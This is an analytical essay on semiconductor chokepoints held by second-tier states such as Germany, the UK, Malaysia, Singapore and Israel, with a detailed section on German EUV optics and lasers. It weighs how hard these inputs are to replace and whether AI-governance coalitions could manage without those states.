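# Smaller holders of semiconductor chokepoints: Germany, the UK, Malaysia, Singapore and Israel, and whether an AI coalition can leave them out

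## How an AI chip is made and which states hold the parts

An AI accelerator is a processor for the repetitive arithmetic of training and running AI models. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration in each layer of the AI industry, estimates that the American company NVIDIA supplies about 86 percent of them. NVIDIA does not manufacture the chips itself. Its accelerators pass through firms in half a dozen countries before reaching a data centre, and at some stages only one or two firms in the world can do the work.

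Since 2022 the United States and some of its allies have used this dependence to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China, and several researchers want to use it to enforce safety rules on AI developers. Most such plans rely on a short list of producing countries. But the supply chain also includes narrower inputs from countries that are rarely on the list: mirrors from Germany, processor architectures from Britain, chip packaging from Malaysia and Singapore, and network chips from Israel. Whether a coalition could manage without these countries depends a good deal on where each one enters the process.

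### From design to wafer

Chip design starts with the choice of an instruction set architecture, which specifies the commands a processor can execute and that software must use. NVIDIA uses its own architecture for the accelerator and one from Arm for the general-purpose processor beside it. Arm is a British-based firm that licenses architectures and ready-made processor cores to other designers. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, calls it the most important commercial licensor of this kind.

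Engineers then use electronic design automation (EDA) software to simulate and check the circuit and prepare the physical layout of its billions of transistors. Three suppliers hold 74 percent of the EDA market, according to Akimitsu's figures. Two of them, Synopsys and Cadence, are American, and the third, Siemens EDA, is the American-based arm of a German group. Designers cannot easily switch suppliers, because the software, the libraries of circuit parts and the foundry's process specifications have to work together. The United States leads in chip design by a wide margin. Besides NVIDIA, it has AMD and Broadcom, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft design accelerators for their own data centres. Chinese designers include Huawei and Alibaba.

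The finished design goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Five firms make about 90 percent of the world's wafers, and two major ones, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, are Japanese. The foundry builds the chip on the wafer in layers. One machine deposits a thin film, another coats it with photoresist (a light-sensitive chemical), and a lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto the photoresist. Etching then removes the material that the pattern leaves exposed, and "doping" adds other atoms to change how the silicon conducts. The cycle then repeats for the next layer. Marciniak cites OECD figures of more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

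Printing the finest layers requires light with a very short wavelength. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nanometres, and one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes all the machines. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. The German firms that make the optics and lasers are among the hardest to do without.

EUV machines get most of the attention, but a foundry also needs tools for deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection, and it can't make chips if any one class of tool is missing. These tools come mostly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Lin notes in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, a survey of lesser-known chokepoints, that the machines that coat wafers with resist for advanced lithography come almost entirely from two Japanese firms.

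Taiwan dominates chip fabrication. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took 72.5 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent. Those shares cover both old and new generations of chip, so they probably understate TSMC's hold on the newest ones. TSMC does not have a monopoly on those, however. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both had products of the "2-nanometre" generation, a label that need not match any dimension on the chip, on the market in the first quarter of 2026. Akimitsu and others still cite a figure of 92 percent for Taiwan's share of leading-edge fabrication, but it comes from a 2021 source.

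### From wafer to finished board

Memory limits how fast an accelerator can run. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of memory chips placed right next to the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it. For the second quarter of 2026, Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50 percent, Samsung 33 and the American firm Micron 18, with rounding. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15, so shares can shift quickly between firms, but the combined share of these two South Korean companies rose only from 79 percent to 83.

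The next step is packaging. Machines saw the wafer into separate chips, called dies, and in ordinary packaging each die then gets a protective case and electrical contacts. *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Hillrichs and Wölfl, 2025) notes that this stage needs relatively little skilled labour and was the first that chipmakers outsourced. Accelerators need a more difficult process called advanced packaging, in which the processor and its memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very dense wiring, and are joined so closely that they work as one device. TSMC's version, called CoWoS, accounts for roughly 90 percent of the advanced packaging that accelerators use. Japanese firms such as Ibiden supply the substrate underneath the interposer.

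Manufacturers test dies before joining them, because one faulty die can ruin a package containing several expensive good ones. They test the package again afterwards. Apart from TSMC, the big packaging and testing contractors are ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and JCET of China. Much of the industry's ordinary packaging capacity is in Southeast Asia.

In final assembly, contract manufacturers mount the package on a board with its power supply and connectors, then put the boards into servers and racks. NVIDIA (2026) lists Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet in its annual report as contractors that assemble, test and package its final products. The first two are Taiwanese. Racks also need network chips, because thousands of accelerators must exchange data as they work. NVIDIA acquired its networking business by buying Mellanox, an Israeli company, in 2020.

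NVIDIA says its supply chain is still concentrated mainly in Asia, but it has begun production in the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Arizona, Amkor and the Taiwanese firm SPIL package them, and Foxconn and Wistron assemble systems in Texas. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports that other board and server work takes place near the data centres, for example in Mexico.

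### What counts as a chokepoint

A chokepoint here means an input to chipmaking that has few suppliers, is hard to substitute and would take a newcomer a long time to reproduce. Supplier concentration is the easiest of these conditions to measure. Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A single supplier gives 100² = 10,000, and four equal ones give 2,500. American competition authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. EUV lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and design software 2,030. Akimitsu puts HBM at 4,174, but Counterpoint's newer shares lower it to about 3,900 (50² + 33² + 18²), between the scores for two and three equal firms.

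Concentration in an obscure input is a worry mostly because the supply could stop, rather than because the price could rise. Akimitsu argues that when an input becomes more expensive, the cost of the finished product rises in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If a chemical makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip and its price doubles, the chip costs only a tenth of a percent more. But the chip can't be made without the chemical. So a state with a small but necessary input has little to gain from charging more for it, and whatever power it has comes from being able to cut off the supply.

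The index does not show whether the other two conditions are met. Lin gives the example of furnaces that grow silicon crystals for wafers. Few countries make them, but they are relatively simple, so other countries could probably learn to build them. Marciniak adds that power over a chokepoint depends on switching costs, stockpiles, and how long buyers need to approve a new supplier or build a new plant. Replacement time, the time it takes to find or build another source and approve it for production, therefore matters at least as much as market share.

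### The leading six and the states behind them

The leading states at the steps above are the United States (design, software, many of the tools), Taiwan (fabrication, advanced packaging, servers), South Korea (memory), Japan (wafers, chemicals, tools) and the Netherlands (lithography). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) names the same five, the United States and four of its allies or partners, and concludes that an agreement to control advanced chips would need the active participation of only these five.

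Adding China gives the "leading six", a working definition that no official body uses. China does not belong on Belfield's list, because the controls he describes are aimed at it and its firms cannot buy EUV machines, but it is too large a producer to leave off a general list. SMIC is the world's third-largest foundry by revenue, and the memory maker CXMT had 10 percent of the market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, in the second quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* reports that Chinese buyers took 33 percent of the machines ASML sold in 2025, counted by unit. China also produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need, and it banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. Chinese organisations also develop frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. In the sample Akimitsu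 uses, they released 79 of the 164 frontier models of 2025, and American organisations released 68. The six are not a bloc. Five of them might act together against the sixth, or all six might sign an agreement.

Hillrichs and Wölfl, using trade data for 2022, find nine core countries where Belfield has five. Germany stands out in their data as a net exporter of chipmaking equipment. Belfield leaves Germany out, even though he mentions advanced optics among the chokepoints that the United States and its allies already control, and the optics in ASML's machines come from Germany.

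A second-tier holder is a state outside the leading six where firms make or design a narrower input that is still hard to replace. The five that matter most here are Germany, the UK, Malaysia, Singapore and Israel.

| State | Input | Main firm or firms | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Optics and lasers for EUV machines | Carl Zeiss SMT, Trumpf | Lithography, inside ASML's machine |
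| United Kingdom | Processor architectures and cores | Arm | Design |
| Malaysia | Packaging and testing | Plants of foreign firms such as Intel | After fabrication |
| Singapore | Packaging, testing and assembly machines; a shipping hub | Plants of foreign firms such as Micron; the toolmaker ASMPT | After fabrication, and in transit to the buyer |
| Israel | Network chips and processor design | NVIDIA's former Mellanox business, Intel's design teams | Design, and the links between servers |

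The entries in the table differ greatly in how hard they are to replace. Carl Zeiss SMT is the only supplier of ASML's optics, according to a summary of ASML's annual report on the blog longform.social, but Malaysia's packaging plants compete with plants in several other countries. The table is also incomplete. Lin's survey includes Austria's EV Group, which makes wafer-bonding machines, and Sweden's Mycronic, which makes laser lithography tools.

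Which state "holds" a part also depends on whether we count the supplier's ownership or its location. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which publishes a widely used data tool on the chip supply chain, assigns each market share to the country where the supplier's ultimate parent has its headquarters. That rule is reasonable for many purposes, but applied strictly it would remove half the entries from the table. Arm would count as Japanese, because the Japanese group SoftBank controls it, and Mellanox and Intel's plants in Malaysia would count as American. But the engineers and buildings are still subject to the laws of the country they are in, so both ownership and location matter to a coalition of governments.

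### Three kinds of coalition

"A coalition on AI" can mean quite different things, and a state that one coalition needs may be of little use to another.

A denial coalition is a group of states that jointly keep advanced chips or chipmaking tools from outsiders. For example, the United States introduced export controls in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands later joined with their own.

The members of a limits agreement, who may include rivals, cap AI development and check one another's compliance. For example, the United States and China might agree not to train models above a certain size and to let inspectors count the chips. A detailed proposal of this type, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests monitoring HBM production, the fabrication of processor dies and the later steps of packaging, testing and server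 assembly, along with key inputs such as EUV machines.

A supply club has the more modest aim of securing its members' supply of chips, minerals and energy, for instance by sharing stocks of gallium or jointly paying for a refinery outside China.

What a coalition would lose if a state in the table stayed outside depends on the type of coalition. If Malaysia stayed outside a denial coalition, restricted chips might pass through the country to a forbidden buyer. If it stayed outside a limits agreement, inspectors could be unable to enter its packaging plants, where finished accelerators can be counted. For a supply club, the main risk would be a stoppage. None of this need happen, because a non-member can keep selling as before, and a member state's laws may reach the firm that owns the plant.

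## How to tell whether an input is hard to replace

Primary gallium scores 9,804 on Akimitsu's concentration index, almost as high as EUV lithography. Gallium would be easier to replace, because refineries outside China could extract it by adding a recovery circuit to existing plants, while a second maker of EUV machines would have no such shortcut. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material of aluminium, and Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing bauxite and zinc streams could yield five times current world production.

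A high market share may only mean that buyers prefer an efficient supplier. Wafer handlers are an example, like the crystal-growing furnaces. Japan had 88 percent of the market in the data Lin uses, from around 2021, but firms in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also make these machines.

Market share can also hide a dependence. *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* cites a survey in which most companies understood their supply risks only as far as their direct suppliers, even though advanced chips often have a single source. A chipmaker with three suppliers can look safe even if all three buy the same part from a fourth firm. Marciniak similarly argues that a second chip designer adds little security if both use the same foundry and packaging line.

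### What makes replacement slow

Replacement time runs from the day a supply stops until chipmakers can use another source at full volume. It depends mostly on what a newcomer lacks, which may be know-how, factory capacity, a licence and the software that goes with it, or skilled people.

Know-how takes longest to acquire when nobody outside the supplier has it. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, a history from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes decades of collaboration between universities, industry and governments. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. A newcomer today would already know that extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography works, so it would probably need less time than the pioneers did.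 Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said in a March 2026 interview that China might have some EUV machines by the end of the decade, and that no one else was close.

A firm that already knows the process mostly needs money and construction time to add factory capacity. An advanced fab costs more than $10 billion, according to *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026), and Patel puts construction at two to three years. Expansion can still be quick. According to estimates used by the research group Epoch AI, TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity grew nearly fivefold, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. TSMC was adding to its own lines, though, and a rival without its experience would presumably have needed longer.

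A licence is a different sort of barrier, because a competitor can write another processor architecture without building anything. But a new architecture needs software before anyone can use it. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) lists compilers, which translate programs into the processor's commands, along with libraries and frameworks. Writing this software once took a team of 50 engineers several years, but smaller teams with AI coding assistants can now do more and more of it. Replacement times for this kind of input are therefore probably falling, while AI coding tools do much less to speed up factory construction. Customers still have to move their own programs across, and Marciniak counts retraining engineers among the costs of switching.

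An input can be hard to replace because too few workers have the skill to make it, even when the method exists. Patel guesses that the German firm that makes ASML's optics has fewer than a thousand people on that work, all highly specialised. Money helps less with a shortage of skilled workers than with a shortage of factories, because a new recruit needs years of practice and someone to learn from.

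The chipmaker must then qualify the new source, which means testing it before relying on it. An input can meet its written specification and still spoil chips, so customers run trial production and check the results. Marciniak notes that even a cheap chemical can hold up production if it must meet extreme purity standards and customers take a long time to approve it. *GaN Power Devices and Converter Architectures for AI Data Centers* (2026) warns of long qualification cycles and few second sources for gallium nitride chips, which convert electricity for servers. Swapping in a nominally equivalent chip may mean changing the circuits that switch and protect it, the filtering of electrical interference and the cooling.

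Marciniak does not say how many months qualification periods last, so anyone estimating a replacement time has to supply the figure from knowledge of the particular product.

### A rough measure of the loss

These considerations fit into a simple formula:

**output lost, in months ≈ s × max(0, R − B)**

Here *s* is the share of chip output that needs the holder's input, *R* is the replacement time in months, and *B* is how many months stocks would last. The "max" makes the loss zero if stocks outlast the replacement time. A result of 3 means a loss of three months of total output, whether all output stops for three months or a quarter of it stops for a year.

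The numbers in these two examples are invented. In the first, a sole supplier makes something that every advanced chip needs (*s* = 1), a replacement would take ten years (*R* = 120), and users hold six months of stock (*B* = 6). The loss is 1 × (120 − 6) = 114 months. In the second, a regional packaging hub handles 13 percent of output (*s* = 0.13), other places could take over the work in nine months (*R* = 9), and stocks would last two months (*B* = 2). The loss is 0.13 × (9 − 2) = 0.91 months.

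The first loss is about 125 times the second, although the shares differ by a factor of less than eight. Most of the gap comes from replacement time. Stockpiling also works much better for the hub's customers. Six more months of stock would cut their loss from 0.91 months to 0.13, while the sole supplier's customers would still lose 108 months.

The 114-month figure is not a forecast, because governments and firms would not leave factories idle for a decade. A coalition may also care only about the next few years. If it looks two years ahead, the sole supplier's figure falls to 24 − 6 = 18 months, and the hub's does not change.

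The value of *s* can be lower or higher than the holder's market share. If a country makes 40 percent of a chemical and producers elsewhere have enough spare capacity to replace half of that, only 20 percent of output depends on the country. But a firm with a tenth of a broad equipment market may make the only version that works for the newest chips, and for those chips *s* is 1.

When supply of an input stops, chip output also falls only after a delay. Making a chip takes months, so wafers already past the affected step still become finished chips. This postpones the loss without reducing it, because output takes just as long to recover when supply resumes.

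### Inputs that go into chips and inputs that go into machines

The formula suits inputs that factories use up with every chip, such as photoresist, gases and blank wafers. It also suits packaging, since every chip has to go through it. Production stops when any of these inputs runs out.

If a supplier withholds a part built into a machine, such as a mirror or a laser, the machine's maker can't complete new machines, but the ones already in chip factories keep running. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* draws a related distinction between chips and the equipment used to make them. It proposes a presumption of approval for sales of AI chips between member states, but not for sales of chipmaking equipment, because a chip typically lasts only a few years and so adds to AI capacity for a short time.

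EUV machines show how much the difference matters. Patel estimated in March that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 of them. ASML shipped 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, and ASML (2026) put its capacity for the standard type at around 65 in 2026. The table is based on a fleet of 275, the middle of Patel's range, with 65 identical machines a year arriving at an even pace until a missing part stops all new deliveries.

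| Years after the stoppage | Planned fleet | Actual fleet | Shortfall | Total output lost, in months of the present fleet's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | 275 | 19% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 405 | 275 | 32% | 5.7 |
| 3 | 470 | 275 | 41% | 12.8 |
| 5 | 600 | 275 | 54% | 35.5 |

The first figure in the last column is the average number of missing machines during the year, 32.5, divided by 275 and multiplied by 12. If there were no stocks, a year without a consumed input that every chip needs would eliminate at least 12 months of output. With a machine part, the loss starts small and grows with the square of the time, so a stoppage twice as long loses four times as much output. A coalition or its opponent would barely notice a six-month interruption, but a five-year one would leave the industry with less than half the machines it had planned.

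The exact fleet size has little effect on the first-year loss of capacity, which is 21 percent with 250 machines and 18 percent with 300. The age of the machines matters more. ASML's *Strategic report* gives 230 wafers an hour for the current standard model and 160 for the one before. If the whole existing fleet were the older model, the first-year loss would be about 25 percent instead of 19.

A missing input would also do more harm as ASML grows. ASML plans to add 30 percent to its capacity for 2027 and is studying another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring it to about 110 machines a year. Patel had expected it to reach a little over 100 only by the end of the decade. He estimates that three and a half machines, costing about $1.2 billion, can make enough AI chips in a year for a gigawatt of data centres, which costs about $50 billion. By that estimate, losing 65 machines could reduce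 the data centre capacity added each year by 19 gigawatts, but only if all of them would have been used for AI chips.

Machines "keep running" only if they are maintained. Marciniak points out that fabs need spare parts, service engineers and continual adjustment. In 2025 ASML earned €8.2 billion of its €32.7 billion in sales from servicing and upgrading machines it had already sold. If the holder also withholds spare parts, the number of working machines begins to fall. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of them fail each year for want of a part. After three years about 200 are left of a planned 470, a shortfall of 57 percent, compared with 41 percent without these failures. Repair can slow the decline. ASML says it reuses 90 percent of the parts that come back from customers and its own factories, and it is moving more repairs closer to customers. Anyone assessing a machine part therefore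 needs to know how often it wears out and who can repair it.

### Where the measure breaks down

The formula treats one input at a time, but shortages can overlap. Suppose two inputs go into every chip and losing them separately would cause losses of 10 and 7 months. If both stop together and separate teams replace them, the total loss is 10 months, because the 7 months fall within the 10 when the factories are already idle. If the same engineers must replace one and then the other, the loss approaches 17 months. Damage also spreads beyond the factories that stop. Akimitsu cites work by Barrot and Sauvagnat, who found that natural disasters at suppliers cost customers most when the input was specific and hard to substitute, and by Carvalho and colleagues, who traced the effects of Japan's 2011 earthquake to firms both upstream and downstream. A count of lost chip output leaves out the orders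 lost by the idle factories' suppliers.

Partial substitutes reduce the loss. Without EUV machines, Chinese chipmakers rely on multi-patterning, which splits a fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn on older machines. This works, but it makes production slower and more complex, according to The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips*. To allow for such methods, multiply the loss by (1 − *q*), where *q* is the fraction of output the substitute can maintain. If *q* is 0.3, the sole supplier's figure falls from 114 months to about 80.

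Choosing *q* is difficult because the result depends on whether one counts wafers or computing power. Patel's interviewer suggested falling back on older "7-nanometre" factories, arguing that NVIDIA's chips had improved only about threefold over several generations when compared in the same number format. Patel replied that the real gap is much larger, because developers spread a big model over hundreds of chips and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. A system of many weaker chips therefore loses more performance than the individual speeds suggest. By Lin's figures, ASML also made about nine-tenths of the older immersion scanners that multi-patterning relies on, so a buyer cut off from both these and newer scanners has to manage with the ones it already owns.

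Akimitsu's evidence from minerals suggests that users more often use less of an input than stop using it. Industry uses nearly 30 percent less rare-earth material per unit than in 2010, yet manufacturers have not switched from copper to aluminium on a large scale, even though the price ratio has been above the supposed switching point for most of the past five years. This favours modest estimates of *q* over assuming that users will find a complete alternative.

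A threat also changes the numbers. Marciniak argues that export restrictions work at first because buyers cannot approve alternatives quickly, but over time encourage stockpiling, research, subsidies and parallel industries. In the formula, a warning lets buyers raise *B* and begin the work that *R* measures before the supply stops. With six months' notice, the packaging hub's customers would have only three months of that work left, and their existing two months of stock would cut the loss to 0.13 months. The same notice would hardly matter for the sole supplier. China's response to the lithography controls fits this pattern. The state-owned firm SMEE is reportedly making progress on a machine for 28-nanometre chips, though this is still far less advanced than EUV.

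However, a threat doesn't always produce a lasting substitute. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan once produced gallium but stopped when cheaper Chinese metal appeared. Investors who expect the original supplier to return and undercut them may never build the second source, in which case *R* stays as long as it was before the threat.

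## Germany: optics and lasers inside a Dutch machine

ASML buys the mirrors and the laser for its EUV machines from two German firms. Carl Zeiss SMT, part of the optics group Zeiss, makes the mirrors that guide the light, and Trumpf, a machine tool and laser manufacturer, makes the laser that produces it. Both are nested suppliers, meaning that their critical product reaches chipmakers only inside another firm's machine.

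If every German EUV mirror leaves Europe inside a Dutch machine, Dutch export rules already govern where it goes, and a coalition that includes the Netherlands might gain nothing by adding Germany. How much Germany would add depends on how hard the German parts are to replace and on what else Germany could sell or withhold.

### From tin droplet to wafer

The lasers in an EUV machine can't emit light of 13.5 nanometres themselves. They produce it indirectly, by heating tin.

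A generator fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber. *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*, an online guide to chipmaking, gives their diameter as roughly 20 micrometres. A laser hits each droplet twice. The first, weak pulse flattens the droplet into a disc. The second heats the disc to several hundred thousand degrees and turns it into plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost electrons. The plasma emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

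Without the weak first pulse, much of the main beam's energy would miss, because engineers cannot focus the beam down to the size of a droplet. Laser Focus World's *LITHOGRAPHY* describes a first pulse that expands a droplet from about 30 micrometres to more than 100, increasing the target's area at least elevenfold. The main laser has an average power of around 20 kilowatts, or 0.4 joules for each of the 50,000 droplets it hits each second. Trumpf reaches such powers by passing a pulse of a few watts through a chain of amplifiers that strengthen it more than 10,000 times.

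The plasma emits light in all directions, so a large curved mirror, the collector, gathers it. Hydrogen gas helps keep tin off the collector. More mirrors, called the illuminator, shape the beam and send it to the mask, a reflective plate with the pattern for one layer of the chip. A last set of mirrors, the projection optics, shrinks the reflected pattern and focuses it on the photoresist that covers the wafer.

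The machine uses mirrors because every material absorbs EUV light. A glass lens would block it, and so would air, which is why the whole light path is in a vacuum, as Zeiss's *High-NA-EUV Lithography* explains. An ordinary polished surface would also absorb most of the light, so Zeiss coats its newest mirrors with more than a hundred very thin layers. Mirrors of this type usually alternate layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary reflects a little light, and the layers are spaced so that these reflections reinforce one another. For light that arrives almost head-on, each pair of layers must be about half a wavelength thick, or 13.5 / 2 ≈ 6.8 nanometres.

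Even a very good coating reflects only about 70 percent of the light, and the losses multiply. Between the plasma and the wafer, the light undergoes ten or eleven reflections, including the one at the mask:

**0.70¹⁰ ≈ 0.028 and 0.70¹¹ ≈ 0.020**

Only 2 to 3 percent of the light that the collector catches reaches the wafer. If a competitor's mirrors reflected 65 percent of the light at each bounce, 0.9 percent would be left after eleven reflections, less than half of what the better mirrors deliver. The competitor would then need a light source more than twice as strong to print as quickly. With mirrors that reflected 60 percent, the source would have to be more than five times as strong.

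A stronger light source can make up for dim mirrors, but not for a misshapen one, which distorts or blurs the pattern. The latest generation of machines, called "High-NA", places the highest demands on the optics. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of the range of angles from which the optics collect light. It rises from 0.33 in the standard machines to 0.55 in the High-NA ones. The finest printable detail shrinks by the same factor, so a given area can hold (0.55 / 0.33)² ≈ 2.8 times as many structures.

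High-NA mirrors are about twice as large as the older ones and take around a year to make, during which Zeiss has to measure their surfaces several times. Zeiss compares this to enlarging a mirror to the size of Germany and measuring it to within 100 micrometres. On a mirror a metre wide, that is about a tenth of a nanometre, less than the diameter of most atoms. No existing instrument could do this, so Zeiss and ASML developed one. It weighs about 150 tons and sits in a vacuum chamber five metres across and ten metres long. A newcomer would have to build something similar to find out whether its mirrors were good enough.

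### One supplier and one customer

ASML's annual report for 2025 names Carl Zeiss SMT as its sole supplier of lenses, mirrors, illuminators and collectors. Zeiss's capacity limits the number of lithography systems ASML can build. If Zeiss ended the relationship, or could not produce optics for a long period, ASML would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business.

The risk sections of annual reports list many remote dangers, so this wording alone would not prove much, but the notes to ASML's accounts are more specific. Zeiss SMT is the only supplier of optical columns (the complete sets of optics) for ASML's lithography systems, and ASML is the only customer for them. Zeiss can make the columns only in limited numbers, and only with its facilities in Oberkochen and Wetzlar. ASML bought €4.41 billion of products and services from Zeiss SMT's holding company and its subsidiaries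 in 2025, up from €3.33 billion in 2023. The 2025 purchases were equal to more than 13 percent of ASML's sales.

Zeiss also supplies the optics, mostly glass lenses, for ASML's older type of machine, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. EUV machines made up only about 48 of the 327 lithography systems ASML sold in 2025, so a stoppage at Zeiss would halt far more than the most advanced product. Buyers of DUV machines could turn to Nikon and Canon in Japan, but buyers of EUV machines would have no other supplier.

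ASML has tried to secure its supply by financing Zeiss SMT. It owns 24.9 percent of Zeiss SMT's holding company, and at the end of 2025 it had €1.9 billion in outstanding loans to Zeiss SMT and €1.2 billion in advance payments. Loans under the terms agreed in 2025 are interest-free. Both companies must approve certain investments and the requirements for Zeiss's lithography products. But ASML states that it cannot direct the activities that matter most to Zeiss SMT's economic performance. The parent company, Carl Zeiss AG, and the factories are German, so ASML could not make Zeiss deliver if a German order forbade it.

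Patel guessed that fewer than a thousand people can do this work, but Zeiss has about 2,000 of its semiconductor division's 8,500 or more employees working on High-NA alone. Patel may have meant a narrower group of specialists, though Zeiss is in a better position to know. Two thousand is still a small workforce for a product that every maker of leading-edge chips relies on.

### Other lasers and light sources

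Trumpf's laser is an extreme version of the carbon dioxide laser, developed from the company's own models. Factories have long used carbon dioxide lasers to cut metal, and other companies know how to build them.

The most obvious alternative is Gigaphoton, a Japanese company that makes light sources for DUV machines. It has designed an EUV source that also uses tin droplets, a pre-pulse and a carbon dioxide laser. The laser has a pre-amplifier and three main amplifiers. In one test it fired 1.8 billion pulses, which would take ten hours at 50,000 a second. That is a serious prototype, but a chip factory needs a source that runs day and night for months. No production EUV machine uses Gigaphoton's source, since ASML builds its own around Trumpf's laser.

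A free-electron laser would make EUV light without the tin or the Trumpf laser. An accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them past rows of magnets with alternating poles. The electrons swerve from side to side and emit light, at a wavelength that designers set by choosing the electrons' energy and the spacing of the magnets. The difficulty is its size. Trumpf, which has an interest in the comparison, says that making EUV light without a laser like its own would take particle accelerators as big as football pitches.

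The American start-up xLight wants to build a free-electron source that could supply light to ASML's machines. At the end of 2025 it was still working towards a prototype, and the US government planned to invest up to $150 million in the company. This option is less mature than the Japanese laser because it requires a new kind of installation next to the factory as well as a new source. Even if it succeeds, the light would have to pass through Zeiss's optics.

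ASML's progress makes any substitute harder to find, because a replacement good enough for today's machines could be too weak for the next ones. *EUV Lithography*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, reports that ASML plans a source with 1,000 watts of EUV light and sees a way to 1,500. The laser would then hit tin 300,000 times a second, compared with 100,000 today.

If ASML nevertheless managed to switch to another drive laser in three years, the industry would lose 12.8 months of its present EUV output, according to the earlier table for a missing machine part. Three years is only a guess, but it is plausible because a working prototype of an alternative already exists and ASML knows exactly what the laser has to do.

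### Other mirrors, and the Chinese prototype

Nothing comparable is available for the mirrors. ASML describes its general approach to suppliers as "single sourcing, dual competence", which presumably means buying a part from one firm while making sure another could produce it. ASML names no second firm for the optics.

Nikon and Canon would be the natural candidates, since both make lithography machines with their own lenses. They dominated the industry before ASML did, but never brought an EUV machine to market. In The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade*, Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, cites their failure as evidence that money and effort aren't enough. However, they were trying to develop a whole machine. A Japanese firm would have an easier task if it only had to make mirrors to ASML's specifications and could test them in ASML's machines.

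China is the one country that has had to try to build its own EUV machine. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported in December that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The account relies mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. Former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse-engineering the company's machines, and Huawei coordinated the companies and state institutes involved. The prototype generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip.

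The two people said the prototype lagged behind ASML's machines mainly because of its optics. The researchers had struggled to obtain anything like Zeiss's mirrors. A state institute in Changchun made the prototype operational by getting EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still needed a lot of refinement. The team salvaged other parts from older ASML machines and bought some from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. It also used restricted components from Nikon and Canon, according to Reuters' sources. The team could get much of an EUV machine this way, but apparently not the most important mirrors.

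The Chinese government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028. People close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

By late 2026 there was more news about Chinese light sources than about Chinese mirrors. In July, Reuters put the prototype years from production, and in August James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, still described it as having made no chips. In October, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source that it said had 90 percent Chinese components. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production, with output power and long-term stability as the main problems. At 15 watts, each exposure would take over thirty times as long as with a 500-watt source, even with mirrors as good as Zeiss's.

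Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Some suspect that China's announcements of progress are meant to attract funding, or to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Ahn says China announced a DUV machine a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of a factory using it in mass production.

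That precedent is weaker than it sounds. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported in July that a Shanghai company had begun producing immersion DUV machines, the more advanced type, and planned to deliver them to major Chinese chipmakers within the year. James gives a target of only five machines a year, against 130 for ASML. Still, Chinese lithography has tended to arrive eventually, even if late and in small quantities.

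China may also have a real ASML machine to study. US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV system could be operating in China, which ASML denied (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). If Washington were right, Chinese engineers would have genuine Zeiss mirrors to examine, but a finished mirror would not show them how Zeiss polished, coated and measured it. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* adds that ASML's machines are of little use without the company's engineers, who set them up and maintain them.

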